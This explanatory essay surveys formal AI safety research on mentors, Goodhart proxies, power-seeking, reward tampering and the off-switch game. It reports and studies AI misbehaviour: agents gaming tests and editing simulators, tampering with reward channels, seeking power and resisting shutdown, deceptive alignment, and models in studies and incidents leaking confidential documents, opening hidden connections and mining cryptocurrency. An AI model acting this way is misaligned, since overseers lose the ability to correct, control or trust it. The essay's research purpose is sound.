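Plaut and colleagues' 2024 model formalizes when an agent should ask for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in real life people see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the agent's. The agent should bring its regret towards zero while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

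It can do so only if advice about one situation is useful in another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell call their version of this assumption local generalisation. Write x for the present situation, x′ for an earlier one, m(x) for the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, a) for the chance that action a is safe in x. The assumption is that some constant L satisfies

> |μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

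Following the mentor's advice from a similar case thus adds little risk, and the possible added risk grows with the distance between the cases. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing spots only by size would break the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent does not need to know L or the right description, but it must be able to measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones.

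Local generalisation is not enough by itself to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the share of rounds in which an agent asks its mentor for help shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose L is 1, situations are spread evenly over 10,000 equal sections, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions in a million rounds. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it must guess there, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and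 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The construction works because the number of sections, and so the variety of possible mentors, grows without limit. The positive theorem excludes this. It requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that a learner could master if catastrophe were impossible. Formally, a standard measure of the variety within the class, its Littlestone dimension, must be finite. A less demanding measure, the VC dimension, is enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few cases. Under either condition, the following algorithm brings both the regret and the share of questions to zero:

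1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In each round it picks a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and notes the action that the policy recommends.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor regardless and lowers the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise it looks for the nearest recorded case in which the mentor chose the recommended action. If that case lies beyond a set distance, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does. If not, it takes the recommended action.

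The weights limit how often the agent differs from the mentor, and the distance rule limits the loss from each difference to L times the set distance. As the period gets longer, the agent uses a shorter distance, so that the number of mistakes multiplied by the loss from each goes to zero.

### Actions with lasting effects

An agent can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful, so the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues also requires the agent to earn reward. It extends the result to Markov decision processes with irreversible changes, no resets and infinitely many states. Regret here compares the agent's history with the mentor's separate history from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1.

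The proof splits this regret into two parts. The agent may end up in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and it may choose worse actions than the mentor would in the states it reaches. The distance rule keeps the second part small. To bound the first, the proof relies on the agent never seeing payoffs, which means it behaves the same way whichever event counts as the catastrophe. The earlier guarantee therefore covers every such event at once, including any transition into a region the mentor would have avoided. The agent's total regret is at most T + 1 times its regret in a version of the catastrophe problem that adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. Since that smaller regret shrinks towards zero, the total is sublinear in T.

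This approach requires a very large number of questions. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, the bound on questions grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table sets all constants in this bound to one.

| Dimensions of a situation | Share of a million rounds spent asking | Rounds needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
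| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues accept that the algorithm is not ready for use. They suggest that data gathered before deployment could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and they describe obtaining one as a major open problem.

### Kosoy's Bayesian advisor

Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses rather than a measure of similarity. Each hypothesis describes both how the world works and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must be "sane", which means it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and always has at least some minimum chance of taking the best action.

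At regular intervals the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it delegates the choice to the advisor if any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action in that state. A sane advisor never takes a fatal action, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The agent also drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, which keeps delegation rare but carries a small risk of dropping the true one.

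Kosoy proved that the agent's regret is sublinear compared with the best possible policy. This is stronger than matching the advisor, because an agent can learn to be excellent from an advisor who is safe but mediocre. The horizon is roughly the number of rounds that matter to the agent's objective, and the number of delegations grows only as its fourth root, which is about 32 for a million rounds.

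But the bound also contains the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. With a thousand hypotheses, the bound exceeds a million, so it no longer guarantees that the agent will ever act alone. The hypotheses must also include the true world, and the agent must be able to calculate the probability of each one. Plaut and colleagues prefer distances to probabilities partly because calculating the probabilities becomes intractable in complex environments. Both approaches restrict in advance what the world could be like. Kosoy lists the possible worlds, and Plaut and colleagues limit how quickly danger can change between similar situations.

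### Does a civilisation have a mentor?

The results suit a surgical robot with a surgeon standing by. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for irreparable harm of any size, including a serious medical error. It is much less clear that anyone could act as the mentor when the harm would be to a whole civilisation.

A mentor-based guarantee only ensures that the agent does as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 40% chance of causing catastrophe, an agent with no regret does too. The 2024 paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

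The mentor's task is easier than it sounds, because a mentor only needs to know one safe thing to do and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because these are complex and unfamiliar. For a new AI system, the safe action might be to switch it off, since people managed without it before.

Handing control to a mentor can stop being a safe option. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that a mentor inherits the results of what other policies have already done, and the guarantee requires the mentor to cause no disaster even from the situation they created. A surgeon who would never have made a particular cut may not know how to repair it. If hospitals and power grids come to depend on an AI system, switching it off may be dangerous. A mentor is also of little use if the system has already made a copy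 of itself that nobody supervises.

Similar past cases are just as scarce. People have much experience with software that fails while they can still correct it, but none with a system that could permanently escape correction. The two situations may look alike in every feature that engineers record but differ enormously in risk, as with the X-ray spots on either side of 3 mm. A good description would clearly distinguish them, but engineers could write one only if they already knew where the danger begins, which is what they hoped to learn from experience.

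*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines what an agent can do without a mentor. In each round, the agent either commits to a plan, which can earn at most 1 point but lose any amount, or abstains and gets zero. The plan works well in one familiar situation, and its payoff can change only gradually with distance from that situation. If situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent can achieve sublinear regret by committing only near familiar situations and avoiding areas that have proved harmful.

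Caution cannot guarantee low regret when every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose an agent faces T situations, each at distance T from the familiar one, and its plan earns either 1 point every time or 1 − LT points every time, where L is a positive constant. Abstaining earns nothing and doesn't reveal which case is real. An agent that never commits to the plan loses T points in the good case, and an agent that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 points in the bad case. Both losses grow linearly with T, so no agent can guarantee sublinear regret.

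A civilisation deciding whether to build something unprecedented is in a similar position, except that not building it may also be unsafe. If one developer holds back, another may go ahead.

### Iterative deployment and the first critical attempt

Cohen and colleagues compare safe exploration to childhood. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that a broken arm is possible but a broken neck is unlikely, and the child learns from mistakes it can recover from. Supporters of iterative deployment think societies can treat AI in much the same way, by releasing systems where errors do little harm, fixing the problems that appear, and only then giving the systems more responsibility.

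The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a system must perform reliably in less critical uses long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. For instance, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so a machine with so little common sense would never gain control of anything important. Organisations normally adopt technology this way, so on this view the gradual path doesn't depend on luck.

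They classify catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war is different because more observation would not remove the uncertainty.

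Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected developments, through measures such as stronger cybersecurity and better-protected infrastructure. They reject nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and leaves society more fragile. They also admit that wide access to AI helps against ordinary abuses but could release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

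AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of the premises, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that controlling an AI system is enough without aligning its goals, and that speculative risks form a separate category. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a report that proposes a global compact on extreme AI risks and makes the more basic objection that some failures could be too catastrophic and irreversible to learn from.

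Learning in stages assumes that behaviour at one level of responsibility predicts behaviour at the next. This is reasonable for a system that misunderstands instructions, because it will also misunderstand them when the stakes are low. The assumption is much weaker for a system that behaves well only while people can still correct it. If two systems act identically in every trial, but one would seize power if it could, each successful trial is equally likely whichever system is being tested. Even a thousand successes do not change the odds, so the decision to hand over power is still the Heaven or Hell problem.

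Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility deceptive alignment. They consider it an engineering problem, and note that defenders can examine the inside of a system and use AI to detect deception. More trials will help only if these methods can tell the two systems apart. The disagreement over deception therefore depends on whether any test available before the critical step would give a different result for each system.

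Resilience also makes some mistakes reversible. Backups, redundant power supplies and people who can still do the work by hand all raise the chance of returning to an acceptable state, and so shrink the harm set. But societies have to put these protections in place before the mistake. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor again prefer resilience to extraordinary restrictions on AI, and discuss why governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

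## Formal models of how a powerful optimiser causes catastrophe

Several mathematical models describe how a capable AI system could cause a catastrophe. They all concern an optimiser, a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some goal. In each model, the harm comes from the optimiser's skill, so a less skilled one with the same goal would do little damage.

### Goals that leave something out

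Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises a version of this law. It models the world as a list of quantities that people value. Resources are limited, so more of one quantity eventually means less of another. A human gives a robot a proxy for everything the human wants, but the proxy includes only some of the quantities. The robot then raises its score on the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

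Suppose a town divides ten units of water a day between farms and households. The value to the town is log₂(farm water) + log₂(household water), so doubling either share adds one point and halving it subtracts one. An AI system controls the valves, and its goal depends only on the farms' water.

| Water for farms | Water for households | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.6 |
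| 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −3.3 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −6.6 |

The system helps at first, because the farms were short of water. Past an even split it does harm, and that harm can grow without limit. With each tenfold cut to the households' water, the town loses about 3.3 points and the farms gain almost nothing, but the system continues because the farms' share still rises.

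Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a process settles, every omitted quantity ends at its lowest possible level. This need not be a disaster, because the true value can fall without limit only if at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough. If the law reserved one unit of water for households, the town's value would never drop below 3.2. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must also lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This condition fails when goods can fully replace each other. If the town cared only about the total amount of water used, every split would be worth the same.

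Their example is a system that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each quantity at 5. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises those two to about 7 each and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.

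One remedy is a robot that leaves unchanged every quantity its proxy omits, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Building one is hard because nobody can list all those quantities. Another remedy is for people to revise the goal at regular intervals. In the town, they would stop the system when the two shares were equal. Regular revision works only if the system changes things slowly relative to how often people check it, doesn't waste water, and leaves people free to change its goal.

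The harm in this model is reversible, since people could always turn the valves back. It becomes irreparable only if we also assume that the households do not survive the drought or that people can no longer reach the valves.

### How much a designer would have to specify

If catastrophe comes from what a goal leaves out, designers could try to leave out less. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated how much information a safe goal would have to contain. They study goals that score only outcomes, regardless of how the system achieves them. Such goals are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

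Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing random action with the skilful pursuit of a random goal. A humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that skilfully pursues a random goal may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid, and its goal is to have few power cuts and code that passes simulated tests. Most power cuts come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

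Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits that the designer must supply:

> bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, for any single outcome, that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the ways the world might be. D measures how much better the proxy has to do than a random goal. The factor 1/p arises because the designer writes the goal before the agent knows which outcomes are within reach. If p is one in a million, a goal that identifies a single safe outcome is almost useless, and the agent needs a list of roughly a million safe outcomes.

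The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If the threshold for safety is 0.5, a random goal scores about 0.01, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues think specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes. If identifying a safe outcome takes one terabyte, the same p gives a bound of about half a billion terabytes.

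The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. This is false of human preferences, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. A second theorem groups similar outcomes together, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the multiplier 1/p can stay just as large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave a fuller treatment to future work.

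They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some proxy that carries very little information does better than no AI at all if designers limit how hard the agent optimises it. Developers already do something like this when they stop training early or keep a system close to the model it started from.

A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose achieving the real end earns 100 points but the agent then needs 1,000 steps to get back into position, while holding the means earns 5 points a step. Pursuing the end earns about 0.1 points a step, so an agent that maximises its average reward keeps the means for ever and never uses it.

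### Taking control of the reward

Even a perfect description of what people want reaches a learning agent through some physical channel. In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced agent would probably interfere with that channel. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. All the agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is whatever number the camera sees.

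The agent can test the camera hypothesis by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6, a thousand rounds remain, and the agent gives the hypothesis a probability of only 1%. The test loses at most one round's reward, or 0.6 points. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can gain 0.4 points in each of the other 999 rounds, so the expected gain is about 4 points. The test is therefore worth running, and if the hypothesis is true, the agent has no further reason to improve the world.

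The AI does have a reason to stop people from removing the card. More energy and stronger defences always make removal a little less likely, and people need the same energy to live. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) similarly argue in *Extinction Risks from AI* that an AI that sets its own reward to the maximum might still gain by surviving for a long time or running many copies of itself.

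The argument assumes that the agent plans rationally over a long period and has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis. It also assumes that the agent gives up little by running its test, has a wide enough range of actions to reach the channel, and can beat people who try to stop it.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

In each of these models, the catastrophe results from a particular goal. Bostrom's premise that almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire resources is part of a broader claim, instrumental convergence, which also covers aims such as staying in operation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known mathematical version of this claim, using Markov decision processes with fixed states and actions but unspecified rewards.

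An agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The right path leads to a room from which it can go to any of three other states and stay there. The agent maximises its long-run average reward, so it goes left only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four states. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be distributed among these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and in the other 18 the best policy is to go right. With 999 other states instead of three, the agent would avoid shutdown under 99.9% of the arrangements.

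Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking any reward function, reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the resulting functions favour each action. At least half favour one action over another if the long-run options the first leads to include a copy of those the second leads to. The result concerns where the agent ends up, so the agent might pass through a state it does not want to stay in, but it cannot pass through shutdown, because it cannot leave.

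"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best score the agent could achieve from there. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has power 2/3. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that touches a ghost is left with one final screen, while a survivor can still reach thousands of situations. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

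Turner and colleagues state the limits of their result. It covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds. An agent that optimises only for the next step has no general tendency to avoid shutdown, and in some environments gaining power is suboptimal for most goals. They had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it away from others. Designers also try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random.

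*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the argument beyond optimal policies to "retargetable" decision-makers, systems that someone can direct at different outcomes by changing their settings. If most available outcomes require power, most settings produce a system that seeks it. The extension applies to a trained system only to the extent that it optimises the reward it was trained on.

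### What random goals can tell us

Philosophers have since tested the step from "power is useful" to "AI systems will take it". Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* models an agent with random desires and examines which choices those desires make rational. In a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to suit the agent better. But with several actions available, the agent is more likely to prefer one that leaves less to chance, because the value of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes, and an average is rarely the highest value available. The agent also tends to protect its present desires and to prefer actions that give it more choices later.

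Gallow found no bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the tendencies that do exist support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. With four actions available, for example, each still has at least a one in eight chance of being the agent's choice. Even the desire to protect one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose co-authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require it.

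Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the claim, but doubts how much it predicts. Tarsney replaces the Markov process with decision trees, in which an agent chooses some branches and chance determines the others, and lets the agent value the final outcomes in any way. Power is still useful for most goals in this setting, but some options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, one branch might lead to money or fame and another to health or knowledge. This problem shrinks as power becomes absolute. A branch from which the agent could bring about any outcome is at least as good as every other branch, whatever the agent values.

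This makes the model more informative about the systems that worry people than about ordinary ones. But it depends on the agent having a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which the model cannot establish.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power may help an agent achieve its goals, that an agent may therefore pursue power, and that it may pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with many goals will sometimes trade a little fairness for a great deal of power. A prediction of catastrophe requires the agent to care so little about the consequences that it would trade everything for power.

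Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be somewhat misaligned, since even a system that slightly overvalues green tea would count. The catastrophic claim requires a system that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or one that can satisfy some other goal so fully that the benefit outweighs disempowerment. Defenders of the claim can answer that the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell result doesn't require a dramatic error, because the goal in the town example just gave household water a weight of zero. The disagreement is over whether future goals will omit things entirely or only weigh them slightly wrongly, and Marklund and colleagues' bound is too sensitive to its assumptions to resolve it.

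### Optimal policies and trained networks

The theorems describe systems that maximise a reward, but developers do not solve for the best policy. They adjust a network's parameters for a limited time, often starting from a model trained on human text, and then freeze it. Turner came to regard this mismatch as a serious weakness of the theorems. Marklund and colleagues leave open the conditions under which frozen systems are safe.

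In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that reward shapes a network's habits during training, but that the trained network will not necessarily pursue reward. Turner has also written of imagining a retraction of the power-seeking paper, to stop people from using it to forecast how trained systems will behave. The same objection applies to the box and the camera, since a network that does not plan for reward has no reason to hold up the card.

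The objection undermines a prediction but does not show that the opposite is true. Training might still produce a network that plans towards its own goals, and the theorems would apply to the extent that it pursued those goals well. Its goals would then matter more than the reward, and developers cannot easily tell what they are. Thorstad agrees that detecting bad goals is hard, and deceptive alignment would make it harder.

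### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovarik and colleagues approach the models from the other direction and ask what a model would have to contain before its verdict counted. The claim they want to test is that virtually any goal, if a system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call it the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, because it says nothing about how much optimisation would be needed or whether anybody could build such a system. They take no position on whether it is true. The argument for it runs as follows:

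1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happy" or "alive" are hard to pin down in physical terms.
2. An imperfect goal gives a system reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as a resource.
3. Enough disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and environment. People would also object, which gives the system a reason to remove them first.
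4. Restrictions do not stop a sufficiently powerful system, because the world offers many ways round them.

For the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot confined to a chalk circle. It could persuade somebody outside to act for it, build a second robot out of its own parts, erase the chalk, or find a trick nobody foresaw.

To explain how to judge a model, they compare the debate to one about a rocket. Bob predicts that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A simple and inaccurate model can test Bob's argument if its Moon moves, but a model in which the Moon stands still cannot, whatever it predicts. Similarly, a model can test a step of the argument for extinction only if it includes the features that step relies on.

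| What the model must include | An example that falls short |
|---|---|
| A genuine attempt to represent the real situation | Chess as a model of a medieval war |
| Human concerns that are built from simpler parts | An agent with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that the agent can alter or take apart | An online meeting space full of fixed objects |
| An outcome that stands for human extinction | A simulation of a distant region with no people |
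| At least one way round restrictions | A model of the Earth inside the game *Minecraft* |

A proof also requires a model in which a team of outstanding experts can find near-optimal strategies and show rigorously that they are near-optimal. Some forms of poker meet this condition, but the real world does not.

By these standards, the earlier models leave out too much to test the whole argument, as Bob's model did by fixing the Moon in place. In the town model, the things people value are the basic quantities, nobody can die, and the system cannot get round a restriction on the valves. The states in Turner and colleagues' fork are defined only by their connections, so none represents extinction. The camera and the card represent one way round a restriction but leave out the rest. Each model can still support the step of the argument that it represents.

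Kovarik and colleagues observe that each condition makes a model harder to analyse, and that none of the examples they use to separate the conditions can be solved exactly. A model rich enough to test the law may therefore be too complex to solve. Researchers could run experiments instead, but the decisive one would require building a very powerful system, which is the danger in question. The paper concludes that current science might be unable to detect the mechanisms behind extinction from AI, whether or not the risk is real.

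Believers in the risk therefore cannot cite a theorem about a small model as proof that powerful AI would kill everyone, and sceptics cannot cite the lack of such a theorem, or a small model in which all goes well, as evidence of safety, because we would expect to lack a proof whether or not the risk is real. Kovarik and colleagues suggest splitting the question into parts that manageable models could answer separately. The parts would then have to be put back together, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step of a path to extinction does not support the whole path.

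### What trained systems have done

Researchers can test some of the steps without building a dangerous system. The best-supported step is that systems exploit badly specified goals. OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one place, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Another agent, whose goal was to leave no tomatoes visibly unwatered, learned to put a bucket over its head.

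Such behaviour can get worse with capability, as the proxy models predict. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes an experiment in which agents were given the wrong reward. The more capable agents departed further from the intended goal than the weaker ones, and the change was sometimes very sudden. Sudden changes would make iterative deployment much less safe.

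Some agents instead learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this system was very simple, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave moral reasons.

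A language model's answers to questions are weak evidence of what it would do, whether they suggest danger or safety. Hadshar reports that larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, more often expressed a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. In 2023 Hadshar found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' intentions, and judged the case for existential risk concerning but inconclusive.

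In later work on models' actions, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2026) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by breaking the instructions, so every pass counted as cheating, and leading models often passed. These models sought a proxy even though they understood the instructions, which weakens Thorstad's suggestion that understanding will prevent proxy-seeking. This isn't power-seeking, since the models gained nothing beyond the task.

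In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers as assistants with email access at an invented company. In one scenario, the model received a goal, then information that the company had moved away from it, and could pass confidential blueprints to an outsider who shared the goal. Models leaked the documents even when nobody threatened to replace them, but none did when there was no threat and no conflict of goals. Nobody had asked for a leak, but the experimenters had supplied the goal and made leaking an obvious way to serve it. The experiment therefore shows what models can do under pressure but does not measure how often they would do it in ordinary use.

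A case closer to the theorems arose by accident when a team linked to Alibaba was training a coding agent called ROME, as the team reported in late 2025. After a firewall flagged unusual traffic from the training servers, the team traced it to the agent. The agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though no instruction called for either. The team attributed this behaviour to the agent's use of tools under reinforcement learning. Computing power and outside access are the kind of resources that instrumental convergence concerns, but the report does not establish that the agent took them as a means to another goal. It might have stumbled on an action that training happened to reinforce, which Turner's account of reward would allow.

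## Systems that are unsure of human preferences and accept shutdown

In the models of catastrophe, a system pursues a fixed goal, and people who want to stop it are obstacles to that goal. Some researchers try to remove this conflict by designing machines that do not know exactly what people want, so that an attempt to stop them gives them useful information about those preferences. Others look for ways to make a machine accept shutdown even if its goal is wrong. If either approach succeeded, people would be much less likely to lose the power to correct or stop an AI system.

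### Assistance games

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell set out three principles for designing a machine. It should aim to realise human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and get its information about them ultimately from human behaviour, which includes pressing an off switch.

The assistance game turns these principles into mathematics. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it, under the name in its title, as a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a machine:

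1. Chance fixes a hidden value θ, which describes what the human wants. The human sees θ. The machine does not, but both players know how likely each value was.
2. In each round both players act, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state.
3. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state, on both actions and on θ.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together maximise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Sharing a reward gives the human a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, even though the game's rules don't require either. In the turn-taking version of the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players can work out what the machine believes about the goal after every move. Someone who wants a shelf sorted by colour might therefore start with the two books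 that make the rule most obvious, even if starting with others would be quicker.

These games are hard to solve because the machine has to keep track of how likely every possible goal is. Early experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Designers still choose the set of goals in advance, and the machine can only learn a goal in that set.

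### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) uses a one-round game to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. The machine moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The machine aims to do what is best for the human, who knows what the action is worth.

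Suppose the machine believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

| The machine's choice | If the action is good | If the action is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 4 points more than acting because the human prevents an expected loss of 4 points while keeping the gain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine never does worse by waiting for a human who always judges correctly, and that it does strictly better if it thinks the action might be good but might also be harmful. For the same reason, free information never makes a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

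The proof assumes that the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. If the switch let the action through at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2 points, and the machine would do better to disable the switch, just as it would do better to protect itself from being shut down by lightning.

Real people fall between these extremes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, good actions go ahead with probability 1 − e and harmful ones with probability e. Waiting is then worth

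> 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Acting is worth 4, so the machine stops waiting once e exceeds one third. This is sometimes the right result. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming the human allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. When β is 5, the human blocks the good action 12% of the time and allows the harmful one 2% of the time, and waiting is worth about 7 points. When β is 20, those error rates rise to 38% and 27%, and waiting is worth 3.9 points, slightly less than acting.

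### Why an uncertain machine may stop deferring

The machine waits because it is uncertain, but learning reduces that uncertainty. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that the action is harmful changes.

| Probability that the action is harmful | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate at which the machine stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
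| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine certain of an action's value will let a human decide whether to shut it down only if the human never makes a mistake about that value. A machine that has finished learning what people want therefore has no reason to accept correction from ordinary, fallible people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous even if the machine has learned correctly, because the human may know a fact about the world that the machine lacks, and may see that a well-meant action would be disastrous.

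The size of the possible harm also matters. If the machine assigns a 0.1% probability to a loss of a million points instead of 20, acting has an expected value of about −990, so the machine will never act without permission. It will wait for the human's decision if the human errs less than about 1% of the time, and otherwise switch itself off. The approach can therefore protect well against irreparable harm, provided that the machine assigns some probability to it.

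*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which programmers make an error in the set of possible reward functions, and the machine loses its reason to obey a shutdown command. If an action is harmless under every goal the machine considers possible, the machine will treat a human's attempt to stop that action as a mistake. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar case. Programmers tell a machine to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The machine uses their reactions to learn whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but it still resists being turned off.

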